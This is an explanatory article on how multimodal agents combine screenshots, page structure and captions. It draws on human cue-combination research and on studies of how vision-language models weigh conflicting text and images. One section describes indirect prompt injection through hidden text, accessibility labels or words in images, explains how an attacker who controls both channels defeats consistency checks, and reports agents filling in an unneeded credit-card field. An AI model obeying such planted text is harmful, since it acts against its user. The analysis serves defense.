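# Reliability weighting and conflict detection between text and images in multimodal agents

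## What a multimodal agent perceives, and how its channels can disagree

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in text and images and controls a computer, phone or robot. Its core is usually a vision-language model, which takes both as input and produces text. Software around the model turns that text into clicks, keystrokes or movements, then sends the model an updated view of the result. This cycle repeats until the task is complete.

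A multimodal agent often gets information about the same thing through more than one channel. On a web page, it may get both a screenshot and the page's code, and these can disagree. People face a similar problem with their senses. They tend to rely more on the more precise sense, and they stop combining senses that disagree too much. It is an open question whether agents should do the same, and whether they should treat disagreement between text and image as a sign of attack.

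Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August 2026. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks orders across the payment company's merchant network, puts agents' orders around Black Friday at 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season. That growth was from a tiny base, and Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) puts agents' share of online orders at well under 1%.

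### One page, four channels

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a blue kettle for less than $50. This is an ordinary task for such a system; Google's *Computer use* lists collecting prices and reviews before a purchase as something developers can build. The agent opens a shop's page for a kettle at $49. A channel is a route by which information reaches the agent, and this page may have four.

The user's request is text. The screenshot is a grid of pixels showing only the part of the page that fits in the browser window. The structural view is a machine-readable description of the page, which can be its HTML, the tree of elements the browser builds from the HTML (the DOM), or the accessibility tree, a slimmer version meant mainly for screen readers. In the accessibility tree, the kettle page becomes a list of short entries, including a heading with the product's name, the text "$49" and a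 button labeled "Add to cart". The tool described in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives every entry a reference tag, so the model can use the tag to press the button instead of finding it in the screenshot.

Captions are the remaining channel, and they come from either the shop or a captioning model. The shop may write a description of the photo into the HTML for blind visitors, and it can put anything it likes there. A captioning model generates its caption from the photo, so the caption carries over whatever the pixels show, along with the model's own mistakes.

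These channels differ in what they can express. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *Tactile*, point out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a working button. The accessibility tree usually records that, but it does not record visual details such as the color of a kettle in a photo.

### Which agents read which channels

Many agents work from screenshots alone. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a loop in which the model requests a screenshot, chooses a mouse or keyboard action, and requests another screenshot. Google's computer-use model likewise receives the user's request and a screenshot and returns an action. Screenshots are attractive because they work for any program with a display. The benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) uses them in its main experiments for this reason, and notes that accessibility data can be incomplete or missing.

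Other agents combine the screenshot with the structural view. Anthropic's browser tool and Chrome extension both do this, and Anthropic describes the extension as reading page text and taking screenshots. OpenAI supplies separate toolsets for screenshot-based control and for reading a page's text and controls, and leaves the choice to the developer. Some agents receive no image at all. For example, the browser-automation project Playwright has a server that gives the model only the accessibility tree.

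In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 68 popular open-source web-agent projects and found that 67.7% encode the page as text and 39.8% use screenshots or rendered layouts. The shares add up to more than 100% because some projects support both.

The choice greatly affects how well an agent works. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 2,910 small web tasks, such as setting a date or filtering a table, and changed only what the model received and how it pointed to items on the page. The pass rates for the six models they ran both ways are as follows.

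| Model | Screenshot plus accessibility tree | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 50.5% |

Part of the gap comes from aiming rather than perception, because the models with the tree could name a button while the others had to give its coordinates. Newer models have also come out since. Still, GPT-5 mini scores 34 points lower without the tree, while GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher. How good a screenshot is as a source of information therefore depends on the model, and anyone who wants to weight channels by their quality has to measure that quality for each model.

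*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the choice of observation determines what an agent can verify and what it can trust enough to act on. An agent that receives only a screenshot has no other encoding of the screen to check it against. It can still encounter conflicts between text and image within the screenshot, such as a description of a blue kettle beside a photo of a red one.

### Which channels ought to match

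Two channels are redundant when they encode the same information. The "$49" in the screenshot and the "$49" in the accessibility tree both come from one piece of HTML, so if they differ, there is an error somewhere. Channels are complementary when they carry different information about the same thing. The kettle's photo shows its shape and colour, and the description gives its capacity and guarantee. There is no reason to expect these to match, because they mostly cover different properties. They can conflict only on properties that both cover, such as colour.

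Redundancy between channels can help an agent even when nobody is attacking it. Software from Liu and colleagues collects accessibility entries and the text that a character-recognition program finds in the screenshot. If recognised text overlaps an accessibility button, the software merges the two into one candidate with a stronger label. It keeps text as a separate candidate if the text is in a region that the accessibility tree does not describe. With this software, the coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of desktop tasks, up from 41.1%.

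Even redundant channels overlap only in part. Anthropic's documentation for its browser tool lists content that often has no useful entry in the tree: drawings that a script paints onto a canvas, embedded video, very long lists, and frames from other websites. The tool can also return entries for elements outside the window, which a screenshot of the window won't show. These differences are gaps in coverage, whereas a cross-modal conflict requires two channels to support incompatible claims about the same thing. A consistency check, which compares channels and flags an input when they disagree, has to distinguish conflicts from gaps, or it will flag every page longer than the screen.

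### Why channels disagree

Some disagreements between text and images arise because the model misreads the image. For example, it can mistake a 9 for a 4 in small grey type and read an amount in a screenshot as $44. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, classify failures of this kind as internal to the agent, separate from external attacks.

Channels can also disagree because of honest mistakes in the content itself. A seller may upload a photo of the red kettle to the listing for the blue one, or a developer may copy a button and forget to change its hidden label. Liu and colleagues describe real accessibility trees as often "incomplete, noisy, stale, or misleading", and they are describing ordinary software that nobody has tampered with.

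Stale data causes disagreement when the page changes between readings. For example, the agent reads the tree, a script on the page updates the price, and the agent takes its screenshot a second later. Both readings were correct when the agent took them. Developers already plan for this. Anthropic's reference tags expire when the page changes materially, and the application must then return an error so that the model reads the page again. OpenAI's sample code checks a button's position when approving a click and again just before making it, because the page may have changed in between.

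The remaining cause is deliberate manipulation, where somebody arranges the page to give the agent a false reading or a false instruction. To the agent, this can look exactly like the innocent causes. For example, text that is in the tree but not in the picture may be a hidden command or just the returns policy at the bottom of the page.

### Random error and chosen error

Suppose each of two redundant channels garbles the price on one page in a hundred, independently of the other. The channels then disagree on about one page in fifty. Both are wrong on only one page in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01), and the chance that both show the same wrong price is even smaller. Under these assumptions, agreement is very good evidence that the agent has read the page correctly. If the shop typed the wrong price, however, both channels will reproduce it, so their agreement is no evidence that the page itself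 is correct.

The calculation fails against an adversary, who can choose where the error falls. Suppose the screenshot shows a price of *p* + *e*₁ and the structural view gives *p* + *e*₂, where *p* is the true price and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are errors. A consistency check measures the gap, *e*₁ − *e*₂. If the errors come from independent noise, a large error in one channel will nearly always create a gap. An attacker who can alter only the structural view and sets *e*₂ to −$30 also creates a gap, of $30, which the check catches. But an attacker who can alter both channels can set *e*₁ equal to *e*₂, which keeps the gap at zero regardless of the size of the error.

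Attackers also choose which pages to corrupt. A channel may be right on 9,999 out of 10,000 ordinary pages and still be wrong on the page where an error benefits an attacker. Accuracy on ordinary pages reflects random errors and puts no bound on the errors an attacker can cause. An accuracy figure may even help the attacker, who will prefer to corrupt whichever channel the agent trusts most.

### The attacker and the measures

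Indirect prompt injection is the attack that matters most here. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish this from direct injection, in which the user attacks the system. In indirect injection, the user is a victim, and the attacker owns or supplies some outside content. The attack works because models do not reliably separate instructions from data, a failure that Xu and colleagues call "instruction boundary collapse". Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the user's.

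On the kettle page, the attacker controls some or all of the content, but not the user's request, the browser or the model. A reviewer controls one paragraph, a marketplace seller controls the photo and the description, and the site's owner controls everything on the site. The placement of the planted text determines which channels carry it. Ordinary visible text reaches both the screenshot and the structural view, hidden text and accessibility labels reach only the structural view, and words inside a photo reach only the screenshot. Wu and colleagues test several of these placements, including visible form text, hidden text and accessibility attributes.

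The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached, but researchers differ on which attempts to count. Wu and colleagues pair every attack with a harmless version of the same task. If the agent resists the attack but also fails the harmless version, they exclude the attempt, because they don't count incompetence as a defense. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed and 40 others are excluded, the plain rate is 20% and theirs is 33%. By their method, the rate was 32.55% across six open-source agents and between 15% and 17% for two commercial ones, over a mix of attacks that also included malicious requests from users.

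Such figures also need a baseline. In the tasks that Wu and colleagues built for prompt injection, the open-source agent SeeAct took the unsafe action in 49.37% of cases with planted text and 50.00% of cases without it. For example, one form had a field for a credit card number that the task did not need, and agents filled it in. Comparing channels would not help there, since the field is visible in all of them.

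The companion measure for a detector is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. A detector that flags every page stops every attack but has a false alarm rate of 100%, so either number alone is of little use for evaluating a detector. Anthropic and Google both offer scanners that look for planted instructions in what the agent sees. These scanners examine the content of a channel, while a consistency check compares two channels, but both face the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

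Both measures also depend on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know the defense and adjust the attack to it. A consistency check might stop every attack in a collection assembled before the check existed, but few of the attacks designed later to get past it. Chhabra and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks got past eight defenses about half the time.

### Four views

There are four main views on how an agent should treat agreement and disagreement between its channels. The first is that it should weight each channel by its reliability, which perception researchers define as one divided by the variance of the channel's errors, so that more precise channels count for more. The second is that it should stop or ask before acting when channels that ought to match disagree. The third is that even agreement is weak evidence, because an attacker who controls a web page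 can make its text and images agree. The fourth is that the agent should trust content according to its provenance, the record of who produced it and how it reached the agent, so that nothing on a third-party web page could count as an order from the user.

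## How people combine their senses, and when they stop

The idea of weighting channels by their reliability comes from research on perception, where the channels are senses. In that field, a cue is a piece of sensory evidence about some property of the world. Ernst (2006), in *A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration*, gives the example of a person about to hammer in a nail. The sight of the nail is one cue to its position, and the felt posture of the arm holding it is another. Both are slightly noisy, so they rarely agree exactly. A weighted average of the two will be more precise than either alone if the weights are right.

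### The weighting rule

When a person judges the true height *s* of a block by looking at it and touching it, sight gives a reading *x*₁ = *s* + *e*₁ and touch gives *x*₂ = *s* + *e*₂. The usual derivation assumes that the errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), with mean zero and variances σ₁² and σ₂².

The person's combined estimate is *w* *x*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂. It is correct on average for any *w*, because neither cue is biased and the weights add up to 1. What remains is to find the *w* that makes the estimate least variable. Since the errors are independent, the variance of the estimate is

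*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which happens when *w*σ₁² = (1 − *w*)σ₂². Solving for *w* gives

*w* = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Reliability is one divided by variance, so each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. Substituting this *w* into the variance gives σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), which means the reliabilities add: 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². The combined variance is therefore always lower than that of either cue.

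The results so far don't require the errors to be Gaussian. When they are, the weighted average is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the height that makes the two readings most probable, and no other unbiased method is more precise. This is why much of the literature calls the rule maximum-likelihood estimation.

Suppose sight has a standard deviation of 1 mm and touch has one of 2 mm. Their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. The combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the standard deviation is 0.89 mm. If the block looks 50 mm tall and feels 53 mm tall, the estimate is 50.6 mm. A plain average would have a standard deviation of 1.12 mm, so adding a second cue with the wrong weight can give a less reliable estimate than sight alone.

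The benefit is modest even with the right weights. Combining two equally good cues reduces the standard deviation by 29%, the largest reduction possible with two cues. If one cue is three times as noisy as the other, the standard deviation is only 5% lower than with the better cue alone.

The combined variance also doesn't depend on how far apart the readings are. If the block looks 50 mm tall and feels 90 mm tall, the rule gives 58 mm, with the same standard deviation of 0.89 mm. With readings this far apart, the person is far more likely to be touching a different block from the one they see.

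### Making one sense worse

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the rule in 2002 by asking four people to judge the height of a virtual bar. The participants saw the bar as a pattern of dots on a stereoscopic display and felt it through two force-feedback devices, one for the index finger and one for the thumb. The researchers added visual noise by shifting the dots randomly in depth, at four levels from 0% to 200% of the distance by which the bar stood out from its background. They kept touch the same throughout.

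Ernst and Banks first measured each sense separately. In each trial, a person compared two bars, presented one after the other, and picked the taller. Ernst and Banks used the errors to estimate how reliable each sense was for this task, then applied the rule to predict how much weight vision would get. Ernst gives the predicted weights as 0.78 without noise, then 0.75, 0.48 and 0.16 as the noise increased.

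In the trials with both senses, the seen and felt heights of one bar could differ by 3 or 6 mm. The other bar's seen and felt heights matched, and the researchers varied its height to find when the two bars seemed equally tall. If a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems as tall as a matched bar of 57 mm, the judgment lies five-sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen height, so vision has a weight of 0.83. The calculated weights were close to the predictions at all four noise levels. The noise level changed at random between trials and each bar appeared for one second, so people must have set the weights within that second.

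Ernst points out that finding the predicted weights does not prove that a person combined the senses. Someone who used sight alone in 80% of trials and touch alone in 20% would produce the same average as someone who combined them with those weights in every trial. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, switching gives an overall standard deviation of 1.26, while combining gives 0.89. Precision is therefore a stricter test than the weights. Ernst and Banks's participants could detect smaller differences in height with both senses than with either one, and the improvement was about as large as the rule predicts.

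The rule also accounts for ventriloquism, in which a voice seems to come from a puppet's mouth. In *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, Alais and Burr (2004) tested the older explanation that vision simply captures sound by blurring the visual cue. Observers located a brief blob of light, a click, or both. For one observer, the standard deviation of the location estimates was about 1° of visual angle for the smallest blob, about 20° for the largest and about 6° for the click. Under the rule, vision should therefore have a weight of 0.97 with the smallest blob and 0.08 with the largest.

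In the conflict trials, Alais and Burr put the light and the click up to 10° apart. With small blobs of light, people placed the event near the light, as in ordinary ventriloquism. With medium blobs they placed it about halfway between the two, and with the largest blobs they placed it near the click. The predictions came entirely from the trials with one sense, with no parameters left to adjust.

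Alais and Burr's evidence on precision is weaker. At the blob size where sight and hearing were about equally good, six observers were on average 1.425 times as precise with both senses as with one, against a prediction of 1.414. The improvement over each person's better sense was significant for the group but not for most of the individuals. The observers had also practiced extensively with the clicks, and the instruction to imagine one ball hitting the screen encouraged them to treat the light and the click as a single event.

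### Judging whether there is one source

Outside the laboratory, people have to work out for themselves which cues belong together. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, a paper from May 2026, gives the example of a hunter who sees a branch move and hears a chirp. Combining the two cues helps the hunter locate the bird if it caused both, but if the wind moved the branch, the hunter should ignore that movement when locating the bird. Perception researchers use the term causal inference for judging whether two cues come from the same source before combining them.

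Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, gave the model that most later work uses. It allows for two ways in which a light and a sound can arise. With probability *p*, a single source produces both. Its position comes from a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, meaning straight ahead, with standard deviation σₚ, and the two readings are noisy versions of that one position. With probability 1 − *p*, there are two sources. Their positions come independently from the same distribution, and each source produces one reading. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the readings share a source:

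P(one source | *x*₁, *x*₂) = *p*L₁ / [*p*L₁ + (1 − *p*)L₂]

Here L₁ is the probability density of the two readings if there is one source, and L₂ is their density if there are two. For Gaussian noise they are

L₁ = exp{−[(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²σₚ² + *x*₁²σ₂² + *x*₂²σ₁²] / (2D)} / (2π√D), where D = σ₁²σ₂² + σ₁²σₚ² + σ₂²σₚ²

L₂ = exp{−*x*₁² / [2(σ₁² + σₚ²)] − *x*₂² / [2(σ₂² + σₚ²)]} / {2π√[(σ₁² + σₚ²)(σ₂² + σₚ²)]}

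The gap between the readings, *x*₁ − *x*₂, appears in L₁ but not in L₂. If both readings come from one source, a wide gap requires large errors, which are rare.

For example, if the cues have standard deviations of 1° and 3°, σₚ is 10°, and the readings fall at equal distances on either side of zero, the ratio L₁/L₂ simplifies to 3.30 × exp(−0.0484*d*²), where *d* is the gap in degrees. The table gives the results for even prior odds (*p* = 0.5) and for a person who strongly expects one source (*p* = 0.9).

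| Gap between readings | Probability of one source, *p* = 0.5 | Probability of one source, *p* = 0.9 | Pull on the noisier cue, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0° |
| 2° | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.3° |
| 5° | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.1° |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.2° |

Some doubt remains even when the signals agree perfectly, because two separate sources can happen to be close together. The prior also matters a great deal. At a gap of 5°, the first person is undecided, while the second is still 90% sure there is one source.

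The last column shows how far the more precise cue shifts the perceived position of the noisier one. In the model, the perceived position is an average of the fused estimate, which would be right if there were certainly one source, and the estimate from a single sense, which would be right if there were certainly two. Each estimate is weighted by the probability of its case. The shift grows with the gap between the cues at first, peaks when the gap is just under 5°, and then falls sharply, so a misleading cue distorts perception most when it is moderately wrong.

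To test the model, Körding and colleagues showed students a flash and played a burst of noise at the same time. Each came from one of five positions between 10° left and 10° right, and the students pressed buttons to report both positions. The analysis covered nineteen students. With four fitted parameters, the model explained 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. The log likelihood was 311 points lower on average for a model that always fuses the cues, but only 25 points lower for one that never does. In this experiment, people were much closer to treating the two cues separately than to always fusing them.

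The fitted prior probability that the flash and the noise had one source was low, at 0.28. This is less surprising given that they shared a position in only five of the 25 possible combinations. It also suggests that the prior depends on the setting. Alais and Burr's observers, who imagined a single ball, presumably had a much higher prior.

Körding and colleagues also applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people pointed to a sound and reported whether it seemed to have the same cause as a light. According to *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference*, when the two were close, people reported one event and pointed to roughly the weighted average of the two positions. When the two were far apart, people reported separate events, and the light either had no effect or seemed to shift their pointing away from it. No kind of averaging should produce a shift away from the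 light, and Körding and colleagues explain it as a selection effect. People tend to report two causes on trials in which noise has already displaced the sound away from the light, so the average over those trials is shifted the same way. Their model reproduced this and explained 87% of the variance in the pointing errors.

In these experiments, the change from combining the senses to separating them was gradual. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review from February 2026, describes the same gradual change in the wider literature on locating sights and sounds, and argues that models with obligatory fusion cannot explain it.

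People also use evidence about the source that is unrelated to the property they are judging. In *The combination of vision and touch depends on spatial proximity*, Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) asked six people to judge the distance between two parallel surfaces that they could see and feel. The researchers oriented the surfaces so that sight and touch were equally precise for each person, because combining the two senses would then help most. Then they moved the seen surfaces sideways, up to 9 cm away from the felt ones.

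When the surfaces coincided, precision was close to the optimum. When they were more than about 3 cm apart, people did no better with two senses than with one. A control experiment ruled out the explanation that each sense was less precise off to the side. Divided attention remains a possible mechanism, and Gepshtein and colleagues consider it compatible with their account.

In every trial of this experiment, the seen and felt distances were equal, and the researchers had told participants that both belonged to one object. Participants' precision still fell to the level of a single sense because the cues came from different places. The equivalent for an agent would be to check where two matching pieces of content came from before counting them as two pieces of evidence.

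### Small conflicts go unnoticed

People do not always notice when their senses disagree. When Ernst and Banks questioned their four participants after the experiment, none had noticed any conflict, although the seen and felt heights had differed by up to 11%. People at a ventriloquist's show know that the puppet cannot talk, but they still hear the voice coming from its mouth. In the McGurk effect, a film pairs a face pronouncing "ga" with the sound "ba", and many viewers hear a single clear "da", which was neither shown nor played, and notice no conflict.

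In *Combining Sensory Information*, Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002) investigated whether people lose the separate readings when they fuse cues. Suppose two cues have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the first goes up by 1 and the second goes down by 4, the weighted average stays the same (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0). A person who retains only the average cannot tell the altered object from the original, even if either cue alone would reveal the difference. The researchers looked for such failures by presenting three objects and asking people to pick the odd one out.

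When people judged the slant of a surface from its texture and from binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' images), they had blind spots for some conflicts between these cues, where they did worse with both cues than with one. These blind spots did not extend to large conflicts. The effect was much weaker when people judged size by sight and touch, so they had kept more of the separate information from each sense.

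Ernst, a co-author of that experiment, attributes the difference to how often the relationship between each pair of cues changes. The relationship between sight and touch changes often, and people adapt to a new one within seconds. To do that, they need to detect that the two no longer match, which would be impossible if they kept only the average. The relationship between disparity and texture stays the same for much longer, and adapting to a change can take days or weeks, so people lose little by fusing them completely.

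People can retain some separate information from each sense without being able to use it freely. Ernst and Banks also asked people to compare a bar they could see and feel with one they could only see, and to ignore touch. Touch still influenced their judgments, though less than complete fusion would predict. Sight influenced their judgments in the same way when they could only feel the other bar.

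A person who tries to detect conflicts will make two kinds of mistake. In the example with standard deviations of 1° and 3°, suppose the person reports two sources whenever the readings are more than 5° apart. Noise alone will push readings from a single source that far apart in 11% of cases, causing false alarms. Readings from two separate sources will fall within 5° of each other in 27% of cases, and the person will miss those conflicts. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses.

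### How close people come to the optimum

Alais and Burr (2019), reviewing the field 15 years after their ventriloquism experiment, call the optimal rule "an excellent model" of how people combine their senses, once the senses are calibrated to each other. Others have found weaker support for the rule, and researchers disagree about how to test it.

The dispute is about which baseline to use. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* (Scheller and Nardini, 2023) shows that comparing group averages, a common choice, can make people seem to benefit from combining their senses when they don't. Suppose that half the people in a study make estimates with a standard deviation of 1 by sight and 3 by touch, and the other half have the reverse. Each sense then averages 2 across the group. If everybody just uses their better sense when both are available,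 the group averages 1. The drop from 2 to 1 looks like a large benefit from combining, although nobody combined anything. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each person's two-sense performance with their performance using their better sense alone.

Scheller and Nardini simulated experiments with 30 people who never combined their cues. When the baseline was whichever sense was better for the group as a whole, up to 100% of the experiments showed a false benefit from combining. False positives stayed within the usual 5% when the baseline was each person's own better sense. Scheller and Nardini report that most published studies, including some of their own and Ernst and Banks's experiment, used the group baseline. Alais and Burr's 2004 experiment used the individual baseline.

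This does not refute the studies on the list. The bias disappears when the same sense is better for everybody, and it does not affect the measured weights, which shifted with noise as the rule predicts. But many reports of improved precision need to be rechecked. Scheller and Nardini also warn against showing only that performance does not differ from the optimum. If one sense is much better than the other, the optimum is barely distinguishable from using that sense alone.

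In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) had 34 participants hold a disk by its edge between thumb and index finger, without looking, and judge its size. The three cues were the distance between the fingers and the dent that the curved edge made in each of the two fingertips. For each person, the researchers tested which of three strategies fitted best: using only the most reliable cue, taking a plain average, or weighting the cues by reliability. Reliability weighting fitted best for eight of 12 people in the first experiment, eight of 11 in the second and 10 of 11 in the third.

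The third experiment provides most of the evidence, because researchers learn much more about how somebody combines cues when the cues disagree. Allen and Goldreich also ran their method on simulated participants whose strategy they knew. When the cues did not conflict, as in the first two experiments, the method misclassified 516 of 1,000 participants who used only the single best cue as weighting by reliability. When misshapen disks put the cues in conflict, as in the third experiment, the number fell to 157.

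In other recent studies, people fell short of optimal combination. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged which of two jars of sand was heavier by looking at the sand, holding the jar, or both. With both, they were more precise than with their better sense alone, but significantly less precise than the rule allows. Scheller and Nardini cite two 2019 papers, by Arnold and colleagues and by Meijer and colleagues, that also report departures from optimal combination.

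Kristiansen and colleagues then replaced the visible sand with an unfamiliar cue, lines on the jar whose angle indicated its weight. After about an hour of training, 30 people could judge weight from the lines, but they were no more precise with both the lines and the felt weight than with the better of the two alone. Six people went on to a longer version with 12 hours of training. By the end, all six judged weight more precisely from the lines than by touch. Only two clearly benefited from having both cues, and one of them had already done so before the training.

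By the end of the training, the worse cue was on average 1.87 times as noisy as the better one, so perfect combination would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 12%. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Still, the result suggests that knowing how to read a precise cue is not enough for people to merge it with a familiar one.

In *Characterization of 2D precision and accuracy for combined visual-haptic localization*, Fischer, Saetti and colleagues (2025) had sixteen adults locate targets on a curved screen, guided by a light, by vibrations from a vest, or by both. The participants were no more precise with both than with the light alone. The screen was a meter away, the vibrations were on the chest and stomach, and only the researchers' mapping connected the two. Gepshtein and colleagues saw the benefit disappear at a separation of about 3 cm, so it is not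 surprising that people did not combine these cues.

Strong evidence shows that people give more weight to the more precise of two familiar cues, but the evidence that they do so optimally is weaker and varies with the task. The argument that agents should weight their channels by reliability does not depend on people doing so optimally, because it can rest on mathematics that holds whenever its assumptions are met.

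### Learning how far to trust a cue

To apply the rule, a person has to know how reliable each cue is. Some of this information comes with the cue itself; a blurred blob, for example, looks blurred. Körding and colleagues note that a population of neurons can encode a whole probability distribution, in which case simple operations on the neurons' activity can combine two cues optimally without calculating a variance.

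A cue can also seem precise but be wrong by a different amount each time, and people can only discover this by keeping track of its past errors. *Trust in haptic assistance* (Gibo, Mugge and Abbink, 2017) tested whether people can do this with a cue from a machine. Ten people used a robotic handle to reach for a hidden target. They saw six dots scattered around the target's position, and the handle pushed their hand toward a point near the target. The push was clear and steady, but its direction was off by a random amount in each trial, with a standard deviation of 1 cm at the target. After each reach, the screen showed where the target had been.

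The dots were tightly clustered in one block of trials and widely scattered in the other. Nine of the ten people gave the dots significantly more weight when they were clustered. On average, the dots had a weight of 0.47 in that block and 0.14 in the other. Across people, the weights also correlated more strongly with the rule's predictions when Gibo and colleagues included the assistance's past errors (0.71) than when they counted only the uncertainty within a trial (0.23), so people had evidently learned something from those errors.

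People still trusted the machine's force too much. Based on the average errors with each cue alone, they should have given the tightly clustered dots a weight of about 0.76, but they gave them 0.47. Gibo and colleagues suggest this may be because six dots in six places look uncertain, while a force in one direction feels definite even when it is wrong. They add that people may also have underestimated how much the machine's errors varied.

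The participants learned the right answer after every attempt, and such feedback is often missing in practice. Without it, they could have told that the dots and the force conflicted, but not which was wrong.

### What the rule assumes

The first assumption is that the errors are independent. If they have a correlation ρ, the best weight for the second cue becomes

*w*₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

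With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best weight for the second cue is 0.2 when ρ is zero and falls to zero when ρ reaches 0.5. A person who kept using weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at that correlation would have a standard deviation of 1.06, slightly worse than with the first cue alone. At higher correlations the best weight is negative, a possibility that Ernst also describes. An agent's channels can share errors much more than eyes and hands do, for example when a shop mistypes a price that appears in both the text and the image.

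The derivation also requires that neither cue is biased. Averaging reduces random error but passes on a share of any constant error. If touch always reads 5 mm too high and has a weight of 0.2, the combined estimate is 1 mm too high, however small its variance. In the block example, the combination has a larger mean squared error than sight alone once the bias in touch exceeds about 2.2 mm. People partly avoid this by recalibrating their senses against each other, which is why Alais and Burr's 2019 endorsement of the model applies only once that calibration is complete.

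Finally, the rule assumes that nobody introduces errors on purpose. Ernst and Banks broke this assumption by giving participants false readings. The participants did not notice, and each false reading shifted their judgment by the size of the error times the weight of the cue that carried it.

Causal inference limits this only if the false cue is far from the true one. The model assumes that an unrelated source could be anywhere, which is why closeness counts as evidence of a common source. A ventriloquist breaks that assumption by moving the puppet's mouth in time with the words, as a real speaker's mouth would move. If a deceiver can make a false cue match as well as a genuine one would, L₁ and L₂ are equal and the match is not evidence either way. The observer then has only the prior, *p*, which has to come from other knowledge about who produced the cue.

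## What current models do when text and image conflict

Vision-language models also have to combine cues, and researchers have adapted the experiments on human perception to study how they do it. A conflict between text and image tests three abilities, and a model can do well on one and badly on the others. Suppose a listing describes a blue kettle and its photo shows a red one. To name the kettle's color, a model has to weigh the description against the photo, and it may or may not notice that the two conflict. If it controls an agent asked to buy a blue kettle, it also has to act on the conflict, for example by opening another photo or asking the user.

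### Weighing text against images

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) studied in isolation how models weigh text against images. They assembled 2,765 examples in which a short passage and an image support different answers to the same question. In one example, the question is "What color is the sky?", the passage describes an overcast, gray sky, and the image shows a blue one. Neither answer counts as correct, because the study measures which one the model prefers.

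Barua and colleagues made both the image and the text less reliable in controlled steps, as Ernst and Banks had done with sight. They blurred the image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced from 0% to 100% of the passage's words with random ones, also at six levels, for 36 combinations per example. In four small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash), preference moved gradually toward the text as the image got blurrier, and toward the image as the passage got noisier.

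The researchers expressed preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Zero means no preference, a positive number favors the text's answer, and a negative number favors the image's. They measured this for each example with the question alone, with the passage added, with the image added, and with both. The result for the question alone is the prior. Subtracting the prior from the result with the passage gives the text evidence, and the same subtraction for the image gives the image evidence. Their rule for the result with both is

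joint log-odds = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior

If a model treated the passage and the image as independent evidence and combined them by Bayes' rule, both weights would equal 1. The weights are fixed for each model and type of image, so blurring an image weakens its evidence but doesn't change its weight. In the human weighting rule, by contrast, a cue's weight depends on its reliability. The ratio of the model's two weights measures integration bias, its tendency to weight one channel's evidence more than the other's, regardless of how strong that evidence is.

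For example, take a model with a text weight of 0.6, an image weight of 1 and a prior of zero. The image evidence is −2, or odds of about 7 to 1 for the image's answer. The text evidence is 3, or about 20 to 1 for the text's answer. The joint log-odds are 0.6 × 3 − 2 = −0.2, so the model prefers the image's answer, with a probability of 55%. If a clearer passage raises the text evidence to 4, the joint log-odds become 0.4, and the model prefers the text's answer, with a probability of 60%. Somebody who only counted answers would call the model image-biased on examples like the first and text-biased on examples like the second, even though its weights are the same in both cases and favor images.

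To test the rule, Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from combinations in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted preferences on new examples in which both were degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variance that each rule's predictions explain.

| Model | Follow the more decisive source | Both weights equal to 1 | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
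| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

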